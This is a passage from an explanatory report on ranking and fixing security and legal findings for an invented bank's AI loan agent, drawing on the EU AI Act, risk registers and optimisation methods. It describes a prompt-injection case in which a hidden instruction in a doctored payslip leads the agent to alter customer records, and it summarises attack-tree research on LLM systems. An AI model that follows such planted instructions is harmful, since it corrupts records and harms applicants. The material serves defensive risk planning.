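E falls under Article 10, on data governance, which requires providers to deal with the origin of their training data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of Article 10 in July 2026 but did not change the requirement on origin.

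F falls under the rule on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. A memo telling loan officers that they may overrule the agent is therefore unlikely to be enough. They also need a practical way to do it, including a way to reverse changes the agent has made to customer records.

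### What Article 15 requires on cybersecurity

The Act also has a cybersecurity rule, which could apply to the bank's other findings. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
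- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with components that somebody else has already trained
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

Article 15 fits finding A closely, because an outsider used a doctored payslip to make the agent change a record. The bank's legal team recorded no finding under Article 15 because it had read only the security policy. Once the team sees the test document and the altered record, it will probably have to reconsider. Merging the lists can therefore add a legal duty to a finding that started as purely technical.

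It is harder to say how much security is enough, because Article 15 requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article and difficulties in applying it to current machine learning. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) describes a disagreement among researchers about whether organisational measures are mandatory as well as technical ones. Narrowing the agent's permissions is clearly technical, but training loan officers to recognise suspicious documents is organisational, so it is less clear whether the Act requires it.

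The Omnibus also added a provision to the Act that treats a system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The bank probably can't use this provision, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies put on the market, and the bank built the agent for its own use.

### The dates, and the missing standards

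None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but the European Union postponed them in the Omnibus:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

So in December 2026, the bank has about a year to close gaps D, E and F. Other laws, such as data protection law, may already impose similar duties, and the bank should record each duty with its own date.

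The Act also exempts existing systems. If the bank's agent is in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly from that date on, so the bank should record this trigger along with the date. Relying on the exemption would be risky, because organisations often replace the models behind their agents. The exemption could also tempt the bank to leave A open in 2028 if the fix meant redesigning how the agent reads documents, since that change could bring the agent under the rules. The bank can avoid this problem by redesigning it before the deadline.

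The delay happened mainly because standards were missing and national authorities weren't ready. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on the high-risk requirements, and they missed the August 2025 deadline. Providers don't have to follow these harmonised standards, but those who do get a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the system complies unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The standards were still to come in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

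The request included a standard on cybersecurity, which should make "appropriate" in Article 15 much more concrete. A standard gives the presumption only once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal, so the bank should check there before relying on a draft. Until then, the bank has to work out what Article 15 requires and write down its reasons. Pötsch recommends starting from ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, and adding controls specific to AI. This is sensible, but a certificate for that standard wouldn't prove that the agent complies with the Act.

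### Keeping the legal verdict and the measured risk apart

Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, compares the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and argues that they treat risk too differently for their verdicts to be merged. Under the Act, risk depends mainly on whether a system's purpose is on a list. Under NIST's framework, an organisation measures risk in context; under the ISO standard, it assesses risk and keeps working to reduce it. A system can therefore be high-risk in law but have a modest measured risk, or the reverse. Dhiman concludes that a combined record should keep all three verdicts rather than average them, so that a low measured risk can't silently override a legal classification.

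This seems right, because the lawyers couldn't tell from an average such as "medium" which duties apply, and the engineers couldn't tell how safe the agent is.

Dhiman's taxonomy has five layers for comparing the three frameworks (their purpose, what they govern, how they treat risk, their controls and their evidence) and eight areas of work that all three share. D, E and F belong to the areas for records, data and human oversight, and A, B and C belong to the area for robustness and security. Every control links to the clauses it comes from and to the evidence that it works. These links serve much the same purpose as the original entries inside one of the bank's merged findings.

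One of Dhiman's two worked examples is close to the bank's case. A financial institution uses AI for credit scoring, registers the system and tags it as high-risk under the Act. It then assembles one set of evidence for certification, internal risk management and the law, including model documentation, bias and performance tests, decision logs, and an assessment of the effect on people's fundamental rights. If its internal measurements are good, it records them next to the high-risk tag but keeps the tag.

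The example is hypothetical and has no measurements or list of findings to rank. Dhiman describes the taxonomy as conceptual and says no field study or controlled experiment has validated it. Dhiman also acknowledges that the choice of documents was selective, that the approach assumes a cloud-based organisation, and that all three frameworks only partly address AI agents. Future work could apply the taxonomy to real systems and count duplicated controls and detected gaps. The claim that one shared set of evidence saves work needs such a test. The case for preserving the verdicts depends much less on testing, because each verdict concerns a different question.

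Measured risk can still affect how much the bank must do to meet a legal duty, but not whether it has the duty. Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, and Article 15 has similar wording on security.

Dhiman's verdicts are also about whole systems. All six of the bank's findings concern the same high-risk agent, so the bank can't use the tag to rank them. Even if it records each unmet duty and its date, it has to decide whether to fix A or F first.

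### Four designs for placing a duty

A ranked plan can include legal duties in at least four ways, and no published study seems to have compared them. Each could put paperwork ahead of a weakness that attackers can exploit, or lead the bank to miss a duty because its measured risk was low. The table shows how each design would treat F in December 2026.

| Design | Where F goes | Could paperwork displace an exploitable weakness? | Could the bank miss a low-risk duty? |
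|---|---|---|---|
| Legal weight in one score | Anywhere from third to last | Yes, with a large weight | Yes, with a small weight |
| Duties always first | Top three | Yes | Unlikely |
| Separate compliance list | Last by risk, with its own start date | Only if both lists need the same staff | Only if nobody watches the dates |
| Decision tree | Depends on the harm to applicants | Only if somebody misjudges the danger | Only if dangerous findings take up all the staff |

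**A legal weight in one score.** Here the bank adds a fixed number of points for an unmet duty, much as CORTEX adjusts its score for legal requirements. If $d$ is the danger score and $w$ the legal weight, the total is

$$\text{Score} = d + w \times u$$

where $u$ is 1 if the finding involves an unmet duty and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the danger scores for A to F are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, and that only D, E and F get the legal weight.

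| Legal weight | Order |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 2.5 | A, D, B, E, C, F |
| 3.2 | D, A, E, B, F, C |
| 5.5 | D, E, F, A, B, C |

With a weight of 2.5, F still ranks last, so a team that fixes only the top few findings will never reach it. A weight of 5.5 puts all three duties ahead of A, an attack that works today. A weight between these can cause both problems at once. At 3.2, for example, the missing logs already rank above A, while F is only fifth.

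If the legal team decides that A breaches Article 15, A also gets the weight and stays first. That order would be better, but it would depend on whether anyone had shown the legal team the test. A fixed weight also ignores the deadline, so F would have the same score a year before the duty applies as on the day before. The bank could increase the weight as the date approaches, but someone would have to choose how fast.

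One can reasonably argue that legal duties should always rank first, because a company shouldn't be free to weigh them against its own convenience, particularly when they protect loan applicants who have no say in the ranking. This argument is strong once a duty applies, but much weaker a year before it takes effect, when the bank still has time to fix A first.

Suppose D takes 4 weeks to fix, E takes 26 and F takes 12. If one team fixes them in turn before A, A stays open for 42 weeks. At the earlier estimate of six successful attacks a year, nearly five more records would be altered, which could have been avoided without missing any deadline. If A is also an unmet duty under Article 15, the rule ranks A, D, E and F joint first and doesn't determine the order among them.

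With **a separate compliance list**, the bank keeps all six findings in its risk ranking and also lists D, E and F with their own dates. The most useful date is the latest day work can start. For a deadline of 2 December 2027, that is 3 June for E, 9 September for F and 4 November for D. This order differs from all the risk rankings because it depends on how long the work takes. The bank should start earlier than these dates to allow for delays.

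This design copes well with changes in the law. When the Omnibus postponed the duties by 16 months, an organisation with a separate list of duties only had to change the dates, not its risk ranking. But the same staff have to work through both lists, so if the start date for F arrives in the same week as a newly discovered attack, the bank needs another rule to decide which to handle first. Fitting the duties into a fixed budget also pushes out other fixes.

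People may also stop thinking of F as a danger once it is on the compliance list. The bank could then write a procedure that satisfies an auditor but that loan officers rarely use, which would not help wrongly assessed applicants.

The last design is a **decision tree**, modeled on SSVC. The bank first asks whether attackers could readily exploit the weakness now, or whether the weakness is already seriously harming anyone. The bank then asks about the legal duty.

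| Serious danger now? | Unmet duty? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any answer | Fix now |
| No | Already applies, or the latest start date has arrived | Start next, ahead of routine work |
| No | Applies later | Schedule before the latest start date |
| No | None | Rank by risk with the other routine work |

The order of the questions matters because if the bank asked about the duty first and acted on every "yes", duties would always come first again. If it asks about danger first, A goes straight to "fix now", and so does B, because the wide permissions make the same attack more damaging. C joins the routine work as long as only internal machines can reach it and there is no sign of exploitation. D and E can wait until their start dates.

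CISA's 2026 directive makes a separate question about the legal duty less necessary, because its deadlines already depend on how exposed and exploitable a flaw is. The AI Act sets one date for all the listed uses, so the bank has to consider danger separately from the deadline.

The tree can still fail if dangerous findings keep arriving and take up all the staff. Managers would then have to find more people when the start date for F arrives, or plan to stop using the agent for credit assessments before the deadline. The tree also only sorts findings into groups, so the bank still has to rank the findings within each group.

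The bank's best option is probably to use both the tree and the compliance list, because the tree needs the start dates in the list. This judgement rests on reasoning about an invented case, not on a trial. The bank would keep the danger and the duty as separate entries, as Dhiman recommends, and use the tree only to decide when work starts.

F's rank then depends on the first question. If the bank counts only its own losses, the answer is "no" and work on F can wait until September 2027. But if the agent's mistakes are leading the bank to refuse suitable applicants, the answer is "yes", and F belongs next to A whatever the law requires. The bank can check for such mistakes by having loan officers reassess a sample of recent refusals without seeing the agent's drafts.

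## How does a ranked list of findings become an ordered list of fixes?

The best order for fixes can be quite different from the ranking of the findings. Fixes differ in cost, a single fix may address several findings, a finding may need more than one fix, and some fixes can't start until others are finished.

Suppose the invented bank has scored the importance of its findings, despite the doubts about what such points mean. A (hidden instructions) gets 10 points, B (wide permissions) 8, C (the library flaw) 6, D (no logs) 6, E (data of unknown origin) 4 and F (no override procedure) 5. Five fixes are available:

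| Fix | Days | Removes | Points | Points per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the tool's permissions | 2 | B and half of A | 13 | 6.5 |
| Patch the library | 1 | C | 6 | 6.0 |
| Require human confirmation | 5 | F and half of A | 10 | 2.0 |
| Add logs | 4 | D | 6 | 1.5 |
| Trace the data | 15 | E | 4 | 0.3 |

With human confirmation, a loan officer must accept each of the agent's assessments and record changes before it takes effect, and can also reject or reverse it. The estimates in days cover only the developers' own work. Approvals and waiting for other teams can extend the same jobs to the weeks the bank allowed when it calculated its start dates.

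A has the most points, but the best first fix is the one for B.

### What fits into ten days?

If the developers have ten days, choosing the fixes is a knapsack problem, named after the task of packing the most valuable load into a bag with limited room. If fix $i$ is worth $v_i$ points and takes $c_i$ days, the bank wants to

$$\text{maximise} \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le 10$$

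where $x_i$ is 1 if the bank carries out the fix and 0 if it doesn't.

Five fixes have only 32 combinations, so the bank can check them all. The best set is permissions, patch and confirmation, which takes eight days and is worth 29 points. The remaining two days aren't enough for logging, which needs four.

Suppose the bank must finish D and F in the same ten days because the legal duties behind them have taken effect. Logging and confirmation take nine days, so only the patch still fits. The total falls to 22. The plan no longer includes the permissions fix, although it has the best return of the five, and B and half of A stay open.

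The bank could avoid this by adding only a day or two. With an eleventh day, it could swap the patch for the permissions fix and get back to 29 points. With a twelfth, it could do all four fixes for 35 points. That is 13 more than it gets in ten days, so it should probably add both days.

The bank could also avoid the conflict by starting in December 2026, when the duties are still a year away. It could then do the permissions, patch and confirmation fixes first, spend the two spare days on logging, and finish the logs on day 12.

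The knapsack calculation selects the fixes but doesn't order them. To keep exposure low, the bank should start with the fix that has the most points per day. Exposure can be measured by multiplying each fix's points by the day on which the bank finishes it, then adding the results. For permissions, patch and confirmation in that order, the sum is $13 \times 2 + 6 \times 3 + 10 \times 8 = 124$. In the opposite order it is 190.

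### The greedy method and dependencies

The bank can also use points per day to choose the set quickly. It takes the fix with the most points per day that still fits, then the next best, and never revisits a choice. This greedy method produces the 29-point set from the bank's list.

The greedy method, which picks fixes in order of points per day, can also produce a poor plan. Given ten days, a one-day fix worth 3 points and a ten-day fix worth 20, it picks the one-day fix and leaves too little time for the other. Comparing the greedy set with the single most valuable fix that fits, and taking the better of the two, guarantees at least half the best possible total. A computer can also find the exact answer by adding one fix at a time and working out the best total for every number of days. For 50 fixes and 100 days, that takes only about 5,000 steps.

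Dependencies between fixes cause more trouble for the greedy method. Suppose the bank can't safely narrow the permissions until it has logs showing which fields the agent uses. The greedy method then takes the patch, confirmation and logging, and runs out of time with 22 points. Logging, permissions and the patch would have taken seven days and been worth 25. The greedy method misses this set because logging earns few points per day unless the bank also counts the permissions fix it makes possible. Treating logging and permissions as one six-day package worth 19 points solves the problem here, since its 3.2 points per day beat confirmation's 2. An exact calculation can rule out any set that includes the permissions fix without logging.

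### Covering findings with the fewest fixes

An organisation that wants to remove every finding, and has fixes of similar cost, faces a different problem called set cover, which is to find the smallest set of fixes that covers all the findings. The greedy method picks the fix that covers the most remaining findings at each step, but it doesn't always find the smallest set. Suppose one fix covers findings 1 to 3, another covers 4 to 6, and a third covers 2 to 5. The greedy method picks the third fix first and then needs both of the others to cover findings 1 and 6, although the first two fixes would have been enough.

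Omondi (2026), in *KEVGraph*, applied set cover to 924 open-source JavaScript projects. The packages they used had 1,046 known flaws, of which 937 had a fix. An exact method found that the minimum number of package upgrades needed to cover all 937 was 417. The greedy method also needed 417, although in theory it could have needed up to eight times the minimum for a list of that length.

The order of the upgrades mattered more than their number. Sorting by CVSS score needed 419 upgrades, and it fixed the first flaw in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws at step 18 and the last at step 251. Omondi's plan fixed all of the catalogued flaws within four steps. It was bound to do well on this measure because it puts those flaws first and there were only five. The delay under CVSS is still a good reason not to order upgrades by severity alone.

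The figure of 417 probably understates the work. Omondi counts a flaw as covered once the plan upgrades one affected version of a package, even if another project runs a different affected version. Omondi also assumes every upgrade is possible and independent of the others, but in practice one upgrade can force another or break the software. The plan also leaves out the 109 flaws that have no fix, which an organisation would have to keep on its list.

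*RiskBridge* (Sheikh, Khatik and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for ordinary software flaws. It looks for small sets of patches that cover overlapping flaws, and measures the risk removed per hour of patching. Compliance rules set the deadlines. The paper reports that each patch covers about 1.5 flaws, and that the method removes 4.7 units of risk per hour, against 3.9 for a commercial product. That comparison depends on the quality of the scores that define a unit of risk.

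Set cover would not shorten the bank's list of fixes, because B, C, D, E and F each have only one fix and the bank needs all five. The method helps when many findings share a cause, such as dozens of flaws in one outdated package.

### Attack-defence trees

The "half of A" in the bank's table is a guess. An attack-defence tree helps an assessor work out how a fix would affect an attack. The root is the attacker's goal, such as a changed customer record. The nodes below it are the steps toward that goal, and each defence is attached to the step it makes harder. The attacker needs only one of the steps below an OR node, but all of the steps below an AND node. For finding A, the attacker must get a document to the agent, the model must follow the hidden line, and the tool must accept the call. Narrow permissions make the last step harder, and human confirmation adds a fourth.

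Bruce Schneier introduced attack trees in 1999, and others later added defences to them. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) applies these trees to a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, shows health records and calls outside tools. The paper has three trees, one for each attacker goal: interfering with treatment, leaking records and blocking access to records.

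Each step gets an exploitability value, the part of a CVSS 3.1 score that reflects ease of attack:

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The factors rate the attacker's position (AV), the attack's complexity (AC), the access rights needed (PR) and whether another person must act (UI). Nagaraja and Bahsi take the values from published software flaws that resemble each step, and argue by analogy where they find no match. An OR node takes the highest value below it, because the attacker will choose the easiest route. An AND node, or a sequence of steps, takes the lowest, because the hardest step sets the difficulty. The calculation includes the damage only once, at the root.

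In the tree for interfering with treatment, prompt injection has two stages. The attacker first gains control of what reaches the model, by one of five routes such as stealing a login or infecting a clinician's computer, and then injects the prompt. Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four sets of defences:

| Defences | Gaining access | Injecting the prompt | Whole path | Score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
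| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Harden one access route | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five access routes | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up and separate the model's inputs | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five routes and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Cleaning up the inputs seems worthwhile because it achieves most of the reduction at a fairly low cost. On another path, where the attacker manipulates the software that assigns tasks to the model and its tools, protecting only the second stage lowered the score to 5.3, the same as protecting both stages. So it's worth calculating the scores for each path separately before deciding where to spend.

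The cost column can't be used to plan a budget, though. Its levels, from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), are ordinal, and the table gives the range of levels within each set, not a total. Hardening all five routes therefore looks no more expensive than hardening one, although it includes the same control plus several more. Nagaraja and Bahsi set out to compare defences under a limited budget, but they never fix a budget or search for the best set within one.

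Some results also follow directly from the rules. Human approval doesn't change the score in the last row because the lowest value determines the score, and the access stage was already at 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this as a useful warning against spending twice on the same reduction. But a second layer of defence can be worth a lot even when the score doesn't change. If two independent steps each succeed 30% of the time, an attack that needs both succeeds only 9% of the time.

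Similarly, injecting the prompt gets harder in the third row even though that step has no defence. This follows from the model's assumption that injection becomes complicated when most access routes do. The assumption is doubtful for the bank, because a hidden line in a document works equally well however the document arrived.

Logging and monitoring don't change the score, because they help people respond to an attack but don't make the attack harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that such measures still reduce risk. If the bank measured benefit only by this score, the fix for D would show no benefit and would never enter the plan.

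They also argue that combining steps into paths lets CVSS distinguish between attacks on language models that get nearly identical scores when rated individually. Their starting scores don't support this, since 13 of the 15 paths score 7.5. The differences appear only after they add defences, and depend on judgements such as "this control raises the complexity from low to high", which they didn't check by running attacks. The bank would do well to use the tree but replace the values with test results, by narrowing the permissions on a copy of the system and counting how many of its attacks still work.

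### When benefits don't add up

The bank's set of fixes is worth 29 points only if the two fixes for A stop different halves of it. This could happen if half of the harmful changes involve fields the agent never needs, so that narrow permissions block those and loan officers catch the rest. If instead each fix independently stops half of all attacks, together they stop three quarters, and the set is worth 26.5 but is still the best choice. If both fixes stop the same half, the set is worth 24, and the bank should replace confirmation with logging for a total of 25.

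Fixes can also be worth more together than apart. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives an example with two defences that cost 5 and 10. The cheapest attack costs 10 with no defence or with either defence alone, but 15 with both. A greedy method that evaluates one defence at a time would select neither, because neither helps alone. The paper's method instead calculates the most that a defender can make an attack cost at each level of spending, which gives managers a curve to choose from.

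A knapsack formula can take account of such pairs with an extra term:

$$\sum_i v_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} p_{ij} x_i x_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is negative if two fixes overlap and positive if they reinforce each other. For permissions and confirmation it would be 0, −2.5 or −5 in the three cases above. With 20 fixes there are 190 pairs, so most organisations would estimate only the few that could change the plan. *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019) instead starts with every countermeasure in place and removes some until the rest fit the budget, recalculating the risk on a map of possible attacks. Because both members of each pair are there at the start, this method can account for pair effects that the greedy method misses.

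The sums are also accurate only if a finished fix removes the whole finding. If loan officers approve nearly everything out of habit, requiring human confirmation will do little about A or F.

### Uncertain costs and specialised staff

Estimates of how long a fix takes are often wrong. The bank's 29-point set still fits if the work takes two days longer than estimated. If confirmation takes eight days instead of five, the set no longer fits, and permissions, patch and logging become the best choice. The set that includes both D and F has no slack, so any delay would force the bank to drop the patch.

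*Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) reports that among 1,672 resolved issues in the Apache software projects' tracker, the average time to resolution was 10.7 times the median. These times include waiting as well as work, so they don't measure effort directly, but a plan based on the typical resolution time would have failed for the slowest issues.

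The ten days of work may also not be interchangeable. Suppose the team that runs the bank's tool has five days and the team that runs its servers has the other five. Permissions and confirmation both need the tool team, which has time for only one of them. The best set is then permissions, patch and logging, worth 25. Stucke found that organisations differed widely in how far they could lend staff between teams. At the software company Qt, borrowing people with relevant experience would have raised the share of critical work that teams could handle from 12.8% to 98.1%. At MariaDB it would have made no difference, because the colleagues with the right experience had no time to spare. Stucke calculated these results from public records of ordinary software work and did not test them in a trial.

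### Fixes that create new weaknesses

A fix can make something else worse. The bank's new logs would contain applicants' personal data, which somebody could steal. If D and F are compulsory and protecting the logs takes another day, logging and confirmation use up all ten days. The patch then drops out of the plan as well, and the total falls to 16.

The risk is greater when a fix changes the model itself. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) examined 32 language models that developers had altered to reduce harmful content, bias or leaks of private data. In 77.1% of 166 tests, a risk that the defence didn't target changed by a statistically significant amount, usually for the worse. Attacks designed to extract data sometimes revealed changes that simple questions missed.

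Meng and colleagues didn't test defences against hidden instructions, so the percentage doesn't apply to finding A. But if the bank retrained its model to ignore such instructions, it should also check whether the credit assessments had become less fair. Researchers have seen similar side effects in other kinds of machine learning. For example, adversarial training teaches a model to resist misleading inputs but can make it more vulnerable to privacy attacks (*Amulet*, 2025). Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, suspect that many of these side effects arise from how closely a model fits or memorises its training data.

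A knapsack calculation that counts only days of development would leave out the running costs and the loss of performance that a defence can cause. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that defences against jailbreaks can make models worse at their ordinary tasks. Simple rules preserved reasoning much better than methods in which the model reflects on its answers, and defences that need several rounds could become prohibitively expensive.

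### Retesting after a model update

Narrow permissions should still work after a change of model because the tool enforces them, but a fix that relies on the model's behaviour may not. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore recommends treating every model update as a security event. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that some newer models wrote less secure code than the ones they replaced.

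The bank may not know about an update, because providers can change a hosted model without changing its name, as Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy*. They propose that users write down what the model must do, group their tests by type of risk, and hold back an update for review if any group falls below its threshold. Grouping matters because an overall pass rate of 95% looks good even if every failure is a successful prompt injection. In a small trial with 25 prompts, one model's code passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent update, but the models' answers also varied between runs, so chance could explain the change.

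*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of change between two versions, the share of test requests that lead to a different type of outcome:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. A change may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies requests that someone should review. It also misses cases where both versions answer but the later answer is worse.

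The bank has to repeat its attacks to learn much from them. If a hidden instruction works three times in ten, a single attempt will fail 70% of the time even when nobody has fixed anything. Nine attempts in a row would all fail only about 4% of the time, since $0.7^9 \approx 0.04$.

The time counted for a fix should include all this testing. Suppose the bank considers a sixth fix, a standing instruction for the model to ignore commands in documents. It takes one day and is worth 4 points, so it would rank third by points per day, ahead of human confirmation. But if the provider updates the model every month and each retest takes half a day, the fix requires seven days of work in its first year and falls to about 0.6 points per day.

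## What happens to the findings that rank low?

A plan covers only the work an organisation has staff for. Suppose the example bank's managers approve two days of development instead of ten. Narrowing the tool's permissions takes both days and removes B (wide permissions) and half of A (hidden instructions). The rest of A has to wait, along with C (the library flaw), D (no logs), E (data of unknown origin) and F (no override procedure). Whether anybody returns to these findings depends on the bank's records.

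### How a finding disappears

A finding can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. A plan limited to findings with at least 6 points leaves out E and F, and one limited to the top three also leaves out either C or D, which are tied. Ticketing software may close any ticket that nobody has touched for 90 days. If C's ticket expires this way, it looks the same in the monthly count as a ticket closed by a patch. A manager may also accept F "until the new procedure is ready", put no date on the form, and then change jobs.

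The same thing can happen on a national scale. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details such as severity scores to every flaw in its National Vulnerability Database (NIST, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that NIST now concentrates on flaws listed in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, and on flaws in software that federal agencies use or that is officially classed as critical. NIST still lists the others, but as "lowest priority". It also moved its backlog of flaws published before March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled".

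NIST acknowledges that its criteria for choosing which flaws to analyse may miss some high-impact ones. Users can email NIST to ask for a particular flaw to be analysed, but they have to notice it first. If an organisation's software treats a missing score as zero, an unscored flaw goes to the bottom of the list however dangerous it is.

### The risk register

A risk register is the standing record of an organisation's risks. The template in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) has columns for each risk's priority, description, category, likelihood, impact and overall exposure. It also has columns for the planned response, its cost, the risk's owner and the current status. Longer notes, such as the assumptions behind a rating, can go in a linked record.

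NIST recommends describing each risk as a scenario with a cause and an effect. For F, instead of "No override procedure", the bank could write: "The agent wrongly rates an applicant as a poor risk, the loan officer has no set way to overrule it, and the bank refuses a suitable borrower."

The wording matters because a companion report, *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), advises risk managers to remove entries that are really vulnerabilities or audit findings, after discussing them with the register's owner. All six of the bank's findings could be described that way. The bank should therefore keep its merged findings in a separate list and link each one to a scenario in the register. Otherwise, someone could delete F while tidying the register.

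Large organisations have many registers, usually one per system, and combine them in three steps:

1. Aggregation: copy all the entries into one place and label each with its source, so that the third entry from the loan agent's register becomes, say, Loan-3.
2. Normalisation: put the entries into one format, for example by renaming columns or translating "high, medium, low" into 1, 2, 3.
3. Analysis: join duplicates, compare the responses, and choose which risks to report to the next level up.

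At the top, executives see a short profile of the most important risks.

Low-ranked risks can get lost when registers are merged. If a register lacks a column, Quinn and colleagues suggest filling it with a default value such as "N/A" or "0". Only "N/A" is safe for F's scenario, because a likelihood of 0 would give it an exposure of 0.

NIST also lets organisations set a minimum exposure for the register, though it warns against leaving risks out arbitrarily. This can hide small risks that add up. Suppose 40 systems each have an independent 1% chance a year of the same failure. The chance of at least one failure is

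$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

If each system's owner applies the minimum separately, all 40 entries may be removed before anyone can combine them. It is safer to combine the entries first and then apply the minimum.

Departments may also respond to the same risk differently. If two have reduced it and a third has accepted it, Quinn and colleagues would list the risk either once for each response or once with both responses. Either way, readers can see that one department is still exposed. Quinn and colleagues also want every manager to be able to read the original registers, so a risk too small for the executives' profile should still appear in a lower-level register.

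### Plans of action and milestones

US federal agencies must keep a plan of action and milestones for each system. Unlike a register, which records risks, the plan lists tasks, the resources they need, intermediate steps and completion dates. It also includes fixes that the agency can't make yet. A plan like this would suit the bank's postponed fixes well, because a missed date is easy to see.

An item can leave the plan without a fix. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed one item on 8 December 2025 because it had accepted the risk, according to its inspector general's office (NRC OIG). That may have been sensible, and the commission said it would keep evaluating software supply risks. But once the item is off the plan, something else has to prompt a review of the decision.

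Totals don't always show how items were closed. FedScoop reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs, in a response disputing an audit, said it had cut the number of plans over a year old by 93% in fiscal 2025. That figure doesn't separate plans closed by fixing the problem from those closed by accepting the risk.

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US federal use, has been moving cloud providers away from these plans. Its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2025) let approved providers ignore the older requirements for formal plans if they followed its new process for handling flaws. Agencies should still use providers' reports to maintain their own plans where relevant, according to FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026).

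### Four ways to close a finding

The bank could adopt a simple rule that every finding stays open until it reaches one of four endings:

| Ending | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Fixed | A test or scan showing that the weakness is gone |
| Reduced | The barrier that reduces it, and who accepted what remains |
| Accepted | The reason, an owner and a review date |
| Shown to be false | Evidence that the original finding was wrong |

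Waiting is not an ending. If C has to wait for the next upgrade, it stays open until then.

A flaw whose risk has been reduced is easy to mistake for one that has been fixed. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) separates remediation, which eliminates a flaw, from mitigation, which lowers its risk, and notes that a fully mitigated flaw still exists. In a notice about CISA's new directive, FedRAMP (2026) says a provider may not need a full fix if it has made a flaw unreachable from the internet or impossible to attack automatically. This can save a lot of work, but the provider then depends on the mitigation staying in place. If an engineer later removes a firewall rule without knowing why it was there, the flaw is exposed again.

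According to NIST, an organization can respond to a risk by accepting, transferring, mitigating or avoiding it. Transferring it usually means buying insurance, which might repay the bank's losses from A but wouldn't correct customers' records. The bank would still have to reduce or accept the remaining risk.

A risk acceptance should expire on its review date, and the finding should reopen if nobody has made a new decision by then. If acceptances renewed automatically, people could forget about the risks. The owner must also have the authority to act on the risk. Quinn and colleagues suggest checking regularly, perhaps monthly, that the named owner is still the right person.

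All this takes time. At 20 minutes of paperwork per finding, closing 300 findings a year would take 100 hours.

### A second look at low-ranked findings

If any framework ranks a finding first but the merged list puts it near the bottom, the bank should have someone read the evidence and either move the finding up or write down why it can wait. This catches findings like C, which one team ranked first but which did badly in the vote counts because two other teams hadn't listed it.

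With four lists and no ties, the rule requires at most four reviews. At the bank, it covers all six findings because the three legal duties are tied for first. A legal list with 30 duties tied for first would produce 30 reviews, so a reviewer may have to consider tied duties as a group. The rule also misses a serious finding that every team ranks second.

Low-ranked findings also need to be checked together. For each one, the bank can record what an attacker needs to exploit it and what the attacker gains. To exploit C, an attacker needs access to the internal network, and gains control of the server that runs the model. With D, nobody can trace the agent's actions. An attacker with a stolen employee login could use C to take over the server, call the record-changing tool and, because of D, leave no log of what the agent did. Narrower permissions would limit the damage, but staff might not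 notice the changed records for months.

A chain of findings can't be more likely than its least likely step, but the result can be much worse than any single finding suggests. NIST recommends giving such combinations their own entry in the risk register. Its example is a website and a customer help desk failing at the same time, which has a different likelihood and impact from either failure alone.

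Six findings make only 15 pairs, but 400 make 79,800. A larger organisation can shorten the search by checking only the pairs in which one finding provides what the other requires. No published study seems to have tested how many serious chains this finds, or whether the first-place rule catches enough mistakes to be worth the reviewers' time.

### When to rank again

A low rank depends on facts that can change. The bank should recheck the affected findings after any of these events:

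| Change | Example | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
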